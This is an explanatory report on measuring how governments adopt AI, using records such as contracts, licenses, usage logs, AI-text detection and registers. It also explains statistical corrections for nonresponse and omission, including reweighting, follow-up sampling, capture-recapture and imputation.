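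Different traces measure different things. *Purchase* means that an agency has paid for AI, *access* that its staff can open it, and *use* that they do. *Reliance* means that the agency's decisions depend on it. The hypothetical harbor permit office, with its chat assistant and its fraud model, would leave quite different numbers in each kind of record:

| Record | What it might show | What it measures |
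|---|---|---|
| Contracts | One for office software, one for permit software | Purchase |
| License list | 1,000 employees can open the assistant | Access |
| The assistant's logs | 600 monthly users, 100 of them daily | Use |
| Published notices | Some text that looks AI-written | Use, in public writing only |
| Permit files | 36,000 of 40,000 decisions made on the fraud score alone | Reliance |

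Neither contract need mention AI. The permit files have the most important number, and outsiders are the least likely to see them.

### AI-written text in public documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 documents from ten sources connected with the US and Chinese governments, dating from 2021 and from January 2024 to April 25, 2026. They ran the documents through Pangram, a commercial program that splits a document into short passages, classifies each as AI-written or not, and gives the share of the document it flags. The 2021 documents are a baseline. Chatbots were not yet in general use then, so nearly anything Pangram flags in them must be a mistake.

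In 2026, Pangram flagged an average of 5 percent of the text from the four US sources (95 percent confidence interval: 1 to 11 percent) and 7 percent from the six Chinese sources (2 to 12 percent). These intervals overlap too much for the pilot to show that Chinese officials use AI more than American ones.

The individual sources differ far more than the two countries do:

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Text flagged | 95% interval |
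|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry (work briefings) | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (news) | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| US Federal Register (documents that mention AI) | 86 | 1% | 0–3% |
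| China's State Council (documents that mention AI) | 19 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Chinese official policy commentary (mentioning AI) | 100 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Chinese ministries (documents that mention AI) | 65 | 0% | 0–1% |

Only the top four results are statistically significant. DARPA's 8 percent comes from 13 documents, so it is about one press release's worth of AI text. The tenth source, news from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, showed no sign of AI text, but it had only five documents from 2026. If 45 percent of that office's releases contained AI text, five chosen at random would still all be free of it about one time in 20.

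The national averages count each source equally, so they depend heavily on which sources the researchers picked. China's average of 7 percent, for example, combines three sources that average about 13 percent with three that average less than 1 percent.

According to Atkinson and O'Bryan, the US signal comes from publications downstream of policymaking, such as essays and press releases, while two of the strongest signals in China come from bodies that make policy. One of these, the Cyberspace Administration, writes many of the country's rules for generative AI.

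That reading seems too strong. The researchers pooled eleven sections of the Cyberspace Administration's website, including news and commentary. One of the documents that Pangram flagged as entirely AI-written is not a rule but an essay praising a plan to make digital services easier for foreign visitors to use. Formal documents from the State Council and the ministries scored 1 percent or less, as did the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. In both countries AI text appears mainly in news and essays, and the contrast may have more to do with the kind of document than with how close AI is to power.

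### How far to trust the detector

Pangram flagged 1 percent of the Cyberspace Administration's text from 2021 as AI-written, and close to none of the text from the other nine sources. A score of 1 percent in 2026 could therefore be entirely error. A score of 10 percent or more is hard to explain that way, although the 2021 baseline can't rule out newer kinds of error. For example, officials who often read chatbot prose may start to write like a chatbot, and Pangram may then flag text they wrote themselves.

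The detector can also miss AI text, since earlier research found that paraphrasing, translation and unfamiliar kinds of writing can cause such programs to fail. If an official rewrites most of a chatbot's draft, Pangram may not flag the result, so the share of documents written with some AI help could be well above the share of text that it flags.

Pangram scored the original Chinese text, so translation did not affect the results. The researchers had an AI model translate some examples, but only for readers. However, most of the evidence that Pangram works well in Chinese comes from the company itself, which is another reason not to rank the two countries.

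Pangram also paid for part of the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan disclose this and defend their choice of detector by citing independent evaluations that rated it the best commercial one. The company has an obvious interest in a new use for its product, but it is less clear that any particular percentage would benefit it. Nearly all of the documents are public, so someone else could check the results by running a different detector on them.

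There is also a method that avoids judging single documents. Liang and colleagues, whose work Atkinson and O'Bryan cite, estimate the AI share of a whole collection from how often certain words occur in it. In simplified form:

observed frequency = (1 − AI share) × human frequency + AI share × AI frequency

Suppose a word such as "pivotal" appears in 1 percent of sentences written by people and 11 percent of those written by AI. If it appears in 2 percent of an agency's sentences, the estimated AI share is 10 percent. The real method combines many words. Liang and colleagues used it on peer reviews for AI conferences and found that AI had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text. The method suits government documents because researchers can use it to detect a trend without accusing any particular official.

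Both methods measure AI use only in writing that a government publishes. They don't show whether AI made a decision or just edited the announcement. In April 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services published a notice that moved its chief information officer's staff into a separate office, and Pangram flagged 51 percent of it. Perhaps someone asked a chatbot to put an agreed plan into the required format. Atkinson and O'Bryan used language models to help draft their own paper, and state that the claims and analysis are theirs.

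The opposite error, missing AI use that exists, matters more for oversight. An office could rely on a model that scores permit applications for fraud in nearly every decision, but a measure of AI-written text would detect no use because the model writes no prose.

Text detection is most useful where the inventory has no data, as with the Defense Department, which publishes two of the four US sources. Even there the evidence is indirect, because *Military Review* publishes essays by individual officers and defense researchers, whose habits may differ from those of Army staff at work. Atkinson and O'Bryan sensibly propose running the test every month on a fixed set of sources and treating a rise as a reason to investigate further through interviews or contract searches.

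### Privacy notices and public statements

Agencies also describe their systems in documents separate from the inventory. *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Lurie, Friedler and colleagues, 2026) compared the inventory with system-of-records notices and information collection requests, according to Das and colleagues. An agency must publish a system-of-records notice when it keeps files on people that it can look up by name or number. It must send OMB an information collection request before it puts the same questions to ten or more members of the public.

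A model that scores benefit claims could therefore appear in the filing for the application form, the notice about the claimants' files, and the inventory. If it is in the first two but not the inventory, the agency may have left it out.

In practice, the three sets of documents are hard to connect. Lurie and colleagues found that systems have no permanent identification number, that some documents are much more detailed than others, and that the inventory comes out only once a year. One privacy notice may cover a database that feeds five AI systems, or none. The share of entries without a match is not an estimate of how much AI is unreported, because ayearly change, a different name or a broader description can also prevent a match.

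A single clear match can still be strong evidence, as Customs and Border Protection's privacy assessments were for its unlisted facial recognition service.

These filings come closest to measuring access, because they show that an agency has a system or is preparing one. They don't show how often anyone uses it, and they include little about AI that handles no personal information, such as a model that forecasts floods. A missing filing doesn't prove that an agency has no system, because the paperwork can lag behind the technology. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* argues that this has happened at the FBI, which has 50 use cases in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory.

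Agencies sometimes reveal their use of AI because they are proud of it. According to FedScoop, the Small Business Administration stated in its May 2023 inventory that it had checked the systems covered by federal information security law and found no AI. Yet the agency had announced that it used AI to vet loan applications. FedScoop also found that a July 2022 presentation for the Environmental Protection Agency's homeland security office included several AI projects missing from that agency's inventory. A spokesperson said the projects were still in development. That may have been a valid reason to omit them, since nobody had clearly distinguished planned uses from exempt research.

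Coglianese and Fu (2023) systematically searched for public information on agencies' AI use. They found 753 AI uses at 87 of 239 agencies (36 percent). Of these uses, 182 were missing from AI.gov, the government's AI portal, but appeared in inventories that the agencies had published themselves.

Looking for AI use from outside an agency also has limits. Coglianese and Fu found 753 use cases at 87 agencies, but by GAO's count, 20 agencies had already reported 1,241 to OMB for fiscal year 2022. Agencies tend to publicize projects that make them look good, and an announced use may be only a plan or a pilot that ended long ago.

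### Comparing registers that cover the same country

A government's complete list of its AI systems should include nearly every government system that others have found in that country. In their 72-country study, Das and Guha compared national registers with two international collections, one by Public Sector Tech Watch, which is mainly European, and one that combines lists from the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development.

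Software proposed 490 pairs of records that might describe the same system, based on names, organizations, web addresses, dates and descriptions. Das and Guha reviewed the pairs by hand and confirmed 81:

| Country | Records in national register | Records in international collection | Records in both | Share of international records matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 74% |
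| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| United States | 3,611 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4% |

The US row uses the combined collection, and the other rows use Public Sector Tech Watch. The combined collection also had two to four records each for Mexico, Uruguay and the United Kingdom, but none of those records matched.

Two lists of British government AI, almost equal in length, had six confirmed systems in common. Such comparisons may make the Dutch and British registers look worse than they are. Das and Guha warn that a record without a confirmed match may still describe a system on the other list. They had no complete set of true matches to test their method against. They also used an AI model to translate the records that were not in English, so a system could easily have ended up with two different names.

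The lists also have different scopes. In the Dutch register, 91 percent of records describe systems in operation, while 41 percent of Public Sector Tech Watch records across all countries are pilots. A Dutch pilot could therefore appear in Public Sector Tech Watch and be properly absent from the Dutch register. The American comparison is even weaker, because one match more or less would change the result by ten percentage points.

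Norway's 74 percent overlap is more encouraging, but high overlap doesn't prove that the lists are complete. If the compilers of one list had copied from the other, the two would match perfectly and could both be missing the same systems. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap to estimate how many systems are on neither list, but only if the lists are reasonably independent and the matches are reliable.

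Registers show whether somebody has described a system, which is closer to measuring access than use. About half of the records with a known stage describe systems in operation, and another 27 percent describe systems in development. The mix varies widely by country. In Colombia, 66 percent of records describe systems in development, while in Mexico 98 percent describe systems in operation.

Many governments have no list to compare. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three of them had a mandatory list of use cases, and ten more had a voluntary one.

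### Contracts

A government usually has to record what it buys, regardless of what its AI office reports, so contracts can reveal AI in places that no inventory covers. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite Cheung and Lau, who compiled procurement records from the second half of 2025 in which the Chinese military explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. These records are good evidence that parts of the military wanted such tools. But a request doesn't show that the military bought the tools, and neither a request nor a purchase shows that soldiers use them.

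AI can also be hard to find in contract records when the contract is with another company. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the US Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through its contract with Palantir, to help with the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A search of contracts for "Anthropic" or "Claude" might have found nothing. A search of titles for "artificial intelligence" would also have missed the Small Business Administration's "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp".

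Other systems have no contract of their own. Das and colleagues found that, of the 2025 inventory entries that had to state how the AI was developed, agencies built 34 percent in-house, contractors or vendors built 37 percent, and agencies and contractors built 26 percent together. Searching contracts could miss about a third of the use cases that agencies already report. It could also miss AI features that a supplier adds to software years after the agency signed the contract.

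The most valuable check would be to compare the contracts with the inventory and ask about every AI purchase that has no entry. This is difficult because agencies filled in the vendor field for only 115 of the 445 high-impact use cases, or 26 percent, according to AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*. Some of the 115 answers are phrases such as "Not available" or "Vendor proprietary" rather than names. AI Analytics did not try to link the names to contracts, because one company may appear under several names and one agency may have many contracts with it.

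Spending is also a poor substitute for counting systems. A $50 million contract for permit software may include a fraud model that cost $100,000, while an assistant that all employees use may come free with their email. Adding up the contracts that mention AI would count the full $50 million as AI spending and leave out the assistant.

Brookings supplements the inventories with federal jobs data and with interviews of current and former technologists from eight agencies. A job advertisement for a machine-learning engineer shows that an agency is trying to build its skills before it buys anything. The interviews can reveal actual use, but they too depend on who agrees to talk.

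### Licenses and usage logs

License counts measure access to AI, so they are useful for finding out whether it has reached most of the staff or only a few specialists. An agency's technology office can normally produce them without asking anyone else. But when an assistant is bundled with office software, every employee has a license from the first day. In an agency of 1,000 people, the count can jump from zero to 1,000 overnight and then stay flat while use grows.

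OMB's form for common commercial AI lets agencies count either licenses or users, so the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's range of 1 to 100 for image editing could refer to either. The harbor permit office could correctly report its 1,000 licenses or its 600 monthly users, so a reader comparing it with another agency might be comparing access with use.

Usage logs are much better evidence of use, because software records each session whether or not the employee remembers or wants to admit it. A log can show how many people opened an AI assistant this week, how often they came back and which offices they work in. If it keeps the text of the prompts, it can also show what they asked for. But someone has to decide what counts as use. One employee may send 40 messages to finish a memo while another gets a whole report from one message, and a transcription tool may start automatically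 at every meeting. Logs also omit any use that happens when staff paste their work into a personal account at home.

The content of prompts can add information about how people use AI that a count of users leaves out. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, more than half of the shared prompts its inspector general reviewed were clinical. But people share the prompts that worked well, and these were not a log of all use, so they can't establish what proportion of AI use at the department is clinical.

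Outsiders rarely see real logs. Prompts may contain patients' details or legal advice that an agency has good reason to protect. Researchers and journalists can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but that evidence again depends on an agency's answer. Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2025) describe a lawsuit by the Democracy Forward Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes government transparency. The suit alleges that four agencies, including OMB, failed to respond to the foundation's requests for records on the use of AI in writing federal regulations.

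Agencies could publish their weekly users, sessions and number of staff with access without releasing any prompts. Those totals would be enough to check a survey. If 43 percent of employees say they use AI at work and the logs of approved tools show that 30 percent do, the gap would suggest private accounts, imprecise survey answers or tools that the logs don't cover.

### Why logs still miss reliance

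Even a perfect log of who opened which tool wouldn't measure how much an agency relies on AI. The Social Security Administration has a model that picks out disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly. A log would show that a person decided every claim, but not that the model had moved some claimants ahead of others.

Agreement between officials and a model is also weak evidence of the model's influence, because logs of their decisions don't record what the officials would have decided without it. Suppose that clerks' decisions match the model's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. If 90 percent would have matched without the clerks seeing the recommendations, the model may have changed as few as 5 percent of decisions. If only 60 percent would have matched, it changed at least 35 percent.

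An agency could measure how much its staff rely on a model by hiding the model's recommendation in a random sample of cases and comparing the results. For example, a permit office might withhold the fraud score for 500 applications and have clerks decide them from the documents alone. If the clerks rejected 4 percent of those and 9 percent of the rest, the score would account for about five extra rejections per 100 applications, with a margin of about two for chance. Some of the extra rejections might be real fraud that the clerks would otherwise have missed, so the test would not show whether the office should rely on the model.

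## Statistical corrections for nonresponse and omission

An analyst who can't get the missing answers can still try to correct for them. Every correction assumes something about the missing agencies, people or systems, and a wrong assumption can make the figure less accurate.

### Reweighting by size and mission

In the example with 200 agencies, 75 percent of the 80 that answered used AI, but the true share among all 200 was 45 percent. Poststratification by size alone recovered the true share. An analyst might also adjust for mission, because an agency that decides individual cases, such as permits or benefit claims, probably has more use for AI than one that maintains monuments.

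The analyst sorts all the agencies into groups, works out what share of the respondents in each group use AI, and applies that share to the whole group:

estimated share = sum over groups of (agencies in group × respondents' share in group) ÷ all agencies

| Group | Agencies | Answered | Of those, use AI | Estimated users in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, decides cases | 40 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
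| Large, other | 20 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Small, decides cases | 40 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Small, other | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 60 | 81 |

The estimate is 81 of 200 agencies, or 40.5 percent. That is far better than 75 percent but slightly worse than the estimate based on size alone. The last group is the weakest part of the estimate because ten agencies represent 100. If one more of those ten had used AI, the estimate would have been 45.5 percent. Even if each group's respondents were a random sample of that group, chance could move the estimate by about 11 points either way.

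*balance* (2023), which describes a software package for reweighting surveys, notes that the method is limited because each added characteristic splits the respondents into smaller groups, until some groups are too small. An analyst who knows how many agencies are small and how many decide cases, but not how many small agencies decide cases, can use *raking*, which adjusts the weights until the weighted counts match both totals.

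Little and Vartivarian (2005) explain in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that adding a characteristic helps only if it is related both to the chance of answering and to what the survey measures. Size meets both conditions in the example, whereas grouping agencies by the first letter of their names would not help.

The assumption that respondents resemble nonrespondents in the same group failed badly in two large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first doses. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 responses per round, and its weights matched respondents to the adult population by age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, but by May 2021 it overstated the share of vaccinated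 adults by 14 percentage points. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week and no weights for education or race, was 17 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was much more accurate, with the official figure within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds.

Vaccinated people were apparently more likely to take part than unvaccinated people of the same age, education and race. (Some of the Household Pulse error may be coverage error instead, because the bureau had a cell phone number or email address for only about 81 percent of households.)

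Bradley and colleagues split the error of an unweighted survey into three factors:

error = correlation between answering and outcome × √((population − respondents) ÷ respondents) × standard deviation of outcome

For the 200 agencies, the product is 0.49 × 1.22 × 0.50, the same 30-point error as before. In a large population with few respondents, the middle factor becomes very large. Only about one in a thousand US adults answered the Facebook survey in a given week, so a correlation of roughly 0.01 was enough to cause a 17-point error. Weights help only if they reduce that correlation.

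Surveys that any official can join carry the same risk. The Partnership for Public Service's *2025 Public Service Viewpoint Survey Methodology* reports that in late 2025 the nonprofit and its partner organizations invited all permanent career civil servants to take part, then weighted the 11,083 valid responses to resemble the workforce. MeriTalk reported that about a third of respondents said their work units were fully or somewhat prepared to use AI tools. The weights can correct for too many replies from one agency, but not for the possibility that people who follow the nonprofit's messages see their agency differently from their colleagues.

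### When reweighting makes the estimate worse

Auerbach gives an invented example in which poststratification moves a nearly correct figure far from the truth. Half of an organization's employees are supervisors, and half of all employees are dissatisfied:

| Group | Share of all employees | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors, satisfied | 40% | 45% |
| Supervisors, dissatisfied | 10% | 45% |
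| Others, satisfied | 10% | 8% |
| Others, dissatisfied | 40% | 2% |

Among respondents, 47 percent are dissatisfied, close to the true 50 percent. Half of the supervisors who responded are dissatisfied, as are 20 percent of the other respondents. Each group is half of the workforce, so reweighting gives an estimate of 35 percent and increases the error from 3 points to 15.

The raw figure was nearly right because two large errors canceled out. The share of people who were unhappy was too high among the supervisors who responded (50 percent instead of 20) and too low among the other respondents (20 percent instead of 80). Reweighting made the second error count for much more, so the two no longer canceled out.

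This can happen when the trait being measured also affects the characteristic used for weighting. In the example, satisfied employees are more likely to become supervisors. Similarly, weighting agencies by whether they have a data science office would be risky, because adopting several AI systems may lead an agency to set one up. Size and mission are safer choices, since AI rarely changes either.

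### Estimating the true share from when people answer

Auerbach's alternative uses the date of each reply. He applied it to the 2022 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which the government sent to about 1.7 million employees, and estimated that 20 percent were dissatisfied. The figure was 31 percent among respondents and 34 percent after weighting.

The share of dissatisfied people among each day's respondents fell from just under 35 percent when the survey opened to just under 27 percent when it closed six weeks later. We would expect this if dissatisfied employees were keener to answer, because they would make up a shrinking share of the people who had yet to respond.

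Suppose an organization has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are dissatisfied. Each week, 10 percent of the dissatisfied employees who haven't yet replied do so, compared with 5 percent of the others:

| | Dissatisfied | Others | Share dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Replies in week 1 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Replies in week 6 | 12 | 31 | 28% |
| All replies in six weeks | 94 | 212 | 31% |

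This simple example comes close to the real survey's response rate, its 31 percent and its downward trend, although only 20 percent of the employees are dissatisfied. At any moment,

dissatisfied share of new replies = *r* × *D* ÷ (*r* × *D* + *S*)

where *D* and *S* are the numbers of dissatisfied and other employees who have not yet replied, and *r* is how many times likelier a dissatisfied employee is to reply at that moment. Here *r* is 2.

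The analyst knows the total number of employees and the dated replies, but not the starting value of *D*, so Auerbach looks for one that keeps *r* fairly steady. If 34 percent of federal employees were dissatisfied, the dissatisfied employees would have been as likely as others to reply at first but only about half as likely by the end. If 20 percent were dissatisfied, they would have been about twice as likely as others to reply throughout.

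Several versions of the model gave about 22 percent, with a standard error of about one point. Extending the downward trend until everyone had answered gave 23 percent. But when Auerbach let *r* change every few days, the model produced unrealistic estimates, because almost any population share can fit the data if *r* can vary freely.

The result therefore depends on *r* being steady, which we can't confirm from the replies. Dissatisfied employees might answer sooner without being more likely to answer in the end, perhaps because satisfied colleagues wait for a reminder. That would produce the same downward trend, and the weighted 34 percent could be right. Auerbach considers a steady ratio the simplest explanation and found similar results in 2018 and 2023. The repetition makes a fluke unlikely, but reminders could have the same effect every year.

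All of this concerns job satisfaction. Applying the method to AI use would require a survey that recorded when each person replied and how many people were invited. AI users could be more or less likely than others to reply, but the ratio would have to stay fairly steady. AI use would also have to stay about the same while the survey was open. If an agency launched a chatbot in week three, later respondents would include more users because more people were using AI by then.

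The method also needs a very large number of replies. The Viewpoint Survey had more than half a million, and the standard error was still about one point. With a similar pattern but only 5,600 replies, the standard error would be about 10 points, too large to be of much use. A few dozen agency inventories would be far too few, and most agencies probably file near the deadline whatever AI they have.

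The government has since made the method harder to use. In July 2026, OPM's director announced in *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (Kupor, 2026) that OPM would no longer run the Viewpoint Survey. Agencies must run their own surveys and may choose the timing and methods. A large department could still add a question about AI and keep a record of when people responded, but results from surveys with different schedules and reminders would be hard to combine.

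### Learning from repeated requests

A related approach compares respondents who answer the first request with those who answer only after reminders. The simplest version assumes that nonrespondents resemble late respondents. If AI use is 80 percent among agencies that file on time and 50 percent among late filers, the analyst would assume 50 percent for agencies that never file. Miao, Li and Sun (2021) write in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* that researchers have relied on this idea for decades despite conflicting evidence.

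Two rounds of requests aren't enough by themselves to correct for nonresponse. For a yes-or-no question, the analyst must estimate five unknowns: the true share of users, and the chance that users and nonusers each answer in each round. The data provide only four numbers, which are the users and nonusers who answered in each round as shares of everyone asked. Miao and colleagues make the estimate possible by assuming that being a user has the same effect on the odds of answering in both rounds. The data can't confirm this assumption, but it is most plausible if the requests are close together and the reason for reluctance, such as embarrassment, does not change.

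A test of the method used a government survey of household spending, in which 1,992 households answered within two contact attempts, 3,287 answered later and 4,430 never did. The method's estimate of typical housing costs was about 9 percent higher than the average among respondents (both averages use logarithms), while standard corrections raised the respondents' average by only about 1 percent. Households that spent more on housing seem to have been harder to reach or more reluctant to answer.

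Correcting for nonresponse can affect some survey questions much more than others. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) adjusts answers to a US election survey, using each respondent's rating of the interview as a clue to how willing similar people were to take part. The adjustment was substantial for a few questions about attitudes and negligible for most. Even if dissatisfied employees were twice as likely as satisfied ones to answer the Viewpoint Survey, there is no reason to assume that AI users were twice as likely as nonusers to answer it.

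### Following up a random sample of silent agencies

A government can avoid most of these assumptions by getting answers from a few of the agencies that didn't reply. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this for mail surveys in 1946. *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers mail a questionnaire, list the people who miss the deadline, and make an extra effort to reach a sample of them.

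In the example, 120 agencies did not answer. Suppose an auditor picks 40 of them at random, visits all 40 and finds AI in 10. Each visited agency represents three silent ones, so the estimate is

60 + 3 × 10 = 90 agencies, or 45 percent of the 200

The 40 agencies the auditor drew may be unrepresentative, so the estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points. By visiting 40 silent agencies instead of all 120, the auditor gets a range of roughly 38 to 52 percent, compared with 30 to 90 percent without any assumptions about the silent agencies.

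The auditor can also use the visits to correct the number of use cases. If the 10 visited agencies have five each, the auditor finds 50, which scales up to 150 across all the silent agencies. Adding the 600 that agencies reported gives 750, the true total in the earlier example.

Counts of AI use cases vary more between agencies than yes-or-no answers do, so an auditor should not rely on a random sample to include the largest agencies. By Brookings' averages for 2025, a large US agency has about 40 times as many use cases as a small one. Among the agencies that didn't answer, it would make sense to visit every large one and a random sample of the small ones.

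The auditor has to choose the agencies at random rather than by suspicion, and nearly all of them have to cooperate. Suppose 10 of the 40 refuse and six of the other 30 use AI. Between six and 16 of the 40 could be users, so the overall share could be anywhere from 39 to 54 percent before allowing for sampling error. That is still a great improvement, but the refusals bring back some of the uncertainty caused by nonresponse.

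*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), which applies the idea to medical records, adds two conditions. The follow-up can't systematically exclude any kind of nonrespondent. If an auditor can't enter any law enforcement agency, for example, the sample provides no information about AI in those agencies. The follow-up also works best when it collects data by a different method. Researchers might telephone patients whose electronic records have gaps, or read their full charts. An agency that ignored one email about AI may well ignore another, so an auditor should visit, interview system owners or read contracts instead.

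*Sample Designs and Estimators for Multimode Surveys with Face-to-Face Data Collection* (2023) describes household surveys that first ask everyone to respond online and then send interviewers to some of those who don't. The interviewers can visit a few nonrespondents in every area, or all the nonrespondents in a few areas. A government auditor could similarly check a few nonresponding bureaus in every department, or all of them in a few departments. The second option is probably cheaper, because access to a department takes time to arrange, but the estimate is less precise if departments differ a lot.

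### Estimating how many systems are on no list

Follow-up sampling helps when an auditor knows which agencies did not respond, but an agency that returns an incomplete inventory looks like any other respondent. *Capture-recapture*, which biologists developed to count wild animals, uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many items are missing from both.

Suppose a department's inventory has 60 AI systems and its contract records reveal 40, of which 24 are in both. The inventory therefore includes 24 of the 40 systems in the contract records, or 60 percent. If it also includes 60 percent of all the department's systems, its 60 entries imply a total of 100:

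estimated total = inventory × contract records ÷ systems in both = 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The lists contain 76 different systems: 36 only in the inventory, 16 only in the contract records and 24 in both. An estimated 24 others (coincidentally the same number) are in neither. Even if every assumption holds, the usual formula for chance variation gives this estimate a margin of error of about 20 systems.

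The method assumes, among other things, that no systems start or stop between the two lists, that the matches are correct, and that being on one list doesn't make a system more or less likely to be on the other. According to *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023), this last assumption, independence, is easily violated and can't be verified from the two lists.

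Prominent systems are the most obvious problem. A $50 million fraud detection platform probably has a contract that mentions AI and an official who remembers to list it. A small model inside a permit program may have neither. Suppose the department has 50 prominent systems and 75 obscure ones:

| | True number | In inventory | In contract records | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 50 |
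| Obscure | 75 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 75 |
| All, in one calculation | 125 | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 |

The overlap comes mostly from prominent systems, so the inventory seems more complete than it is. The analyst concludes that 24 systems are missing from both lists when the true number is 49. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right total, but only if the analyst can tell which systems are prominent and the lists are independent within each group.

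The estimate can also be too high. In-house systems normally have no contract of their own, so contract records can only show whether the inventory includes systems that the department bought. If officials list in-house systems more reliably than bought ones, the inventory is more complete than the contract records suggest. This is a realistic possibility, because some of the known omissions at the IRS were contractors' tools. If officials instead compile the inventory by searching the contracts, the two lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

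### A test on deaths during arrest

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used capture-recapture to check a program that shared some of the AI inventory's weaknesses. The program relied on voluntary reports from state and local agencies about people who died during arrest. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty, 2015) compared the program's records of killings by police with a separate FBI list for eight years between 2003 and 2011. The program had 3,620 deaths, the FBI had 3,385, and 1,681 were on both lists.

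The simple formula gives about 7,290 deaths. The bureau's more detailed calculation, which treated groups of cases separately, gave 7,427, of which 28 percent were on neither list. Many of the missing deaths were certainly real. After the program began searching the web for cases and asking states to confirm them, its yearly total rose from an average of 406 to 689 in 2011.

Ball and Lum, of the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argued that even 7,427 was probably much too low. In *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, they point out that the program found killings only through the media in 26 states. A death that attracts reporters may also be more likely to reach the FBI's list, just as a prominent AI system may be more likely to appear in both an inventory and contract records.

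To see how much this could matter, Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, used evidence from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had at least three lists of killings. In those countries, 68 to 93 percent of the pairs of lists overlapped more than independent lists would have. When they assumed similar dependence between the US lists, they estimated about 10,000 deaths, with 47 percent on neither list. Records from wars may be a poor guide to American police reports, so the 10,000 figure is better evidence that the official estimate was fragile than of the true number of deaths.

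A third list lets an analyst estimate how each pair of lists is related. For example, a department that has an inventory and contract records could use privacy notices as the third list. Three lists divide the known systems into seven groups, such as systems that appear only in the inventory. The model that Lum and Ball describe also has seven unknowns when it includes the relationship between every pair of lists. It can therefore fit the data exactly, so no data are left to test it.

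### How matching errors change the estimate

The formula divides by the overlap, so a few matching errors can change the estimate greatly. If the analyst misses six of the 24 true matches because the systems have different names in the two lists, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. If the analyst instead adds six false matches, it falls to 80.

In government AI records, it is easy to match two different systems by mistake or to miss a true match. Das and colleagues could not decide whether the "NIH Grants Virtual Assistant" and the "NBS Virtual Assistant" were the same system, although this pair had a higher similarity score than the two "Taxpayer 90" entries, which they accepted as a match. For 2024 and 2025, their automatic rules alone would have missed 13 percent of the matches they eventually accepted. Missing the same proportion of the overlap between two lists would make a capture-recapture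 estimate 15 percent too high.

Those entries at least came from two editions of the same inventory. An inventory and a contract database are harder to match because they have less in common, and a contract may not describe the system at all. When matching is this difficult, the method can produce absurd results. Applied to the two lists of British government AI, which had 133 and 135 records but only six confirmed matches, it would estimate nearly 3,000 systems.

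### Filling in blank answers

*Imputation* replaces a missing answer with an estimate. In a common version, the analyst copies the answer from a similar entry, called a *donor*. For example, if three of an agency's 60 entries don't give a stage of development, the analyst could use the stages of similar projects at the same agency. It is better to do this several times with different donors and report how much the results vary, because otherwise the estimates count as real answers and the total looks too precise.

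Filling blanks with answers from similar entries works when the blanks are scattered and such answers exist, but it works poorly for the US inventory, where whole departments leave a question blank. One question asks whether the people who operate a high-impact system have received enough training. Das and colleagues found that only 18.1 percent of the use cases that had to answer reported established training, which implies 41 of the 227 deployed high-impact use cases. VA left the question blank every time, so none of its 94 use cases could supply an answer for the others.

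An analyst could instead fill in VA's missing answers using those from other agencies. Among their 133 use cases, 31 percent had established training, so this method would give 31 percent government-wide. But most of the positive answers came from DHS and the Social Security Administration, while every Justice entry reported that training was in progress, and the file doesn't show which of these agencies VA resembles. The overall share could be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of VA's use cases had established training, to 59 percent, if all of them did.

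VA later answered the risk questions for 90 of these use cases, so an analyst could compare imputed answers with real ones. This would be a useful test of imputation before anyone relied on it for other agencies.

Another option is to reuse an agency's answer from the previous year. This would work for a fact that rarely changes, such as the date a system began operating, but it would have failed for security authorization at the Interior Department, where 52 matched use cases changed from "yes" in 2024 to "no" in 2025.

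### Testing how much an assumption matters

A *sensitivity analysis* repeats a calculation under different assumptions to show how much the result depends on them. The study of arrest-related deaths did this for agencies that had reported nothing. It estimated a total of 7,427 deaths if those agencies had none to report, and 9,937 if they resembled the agencies that reported.

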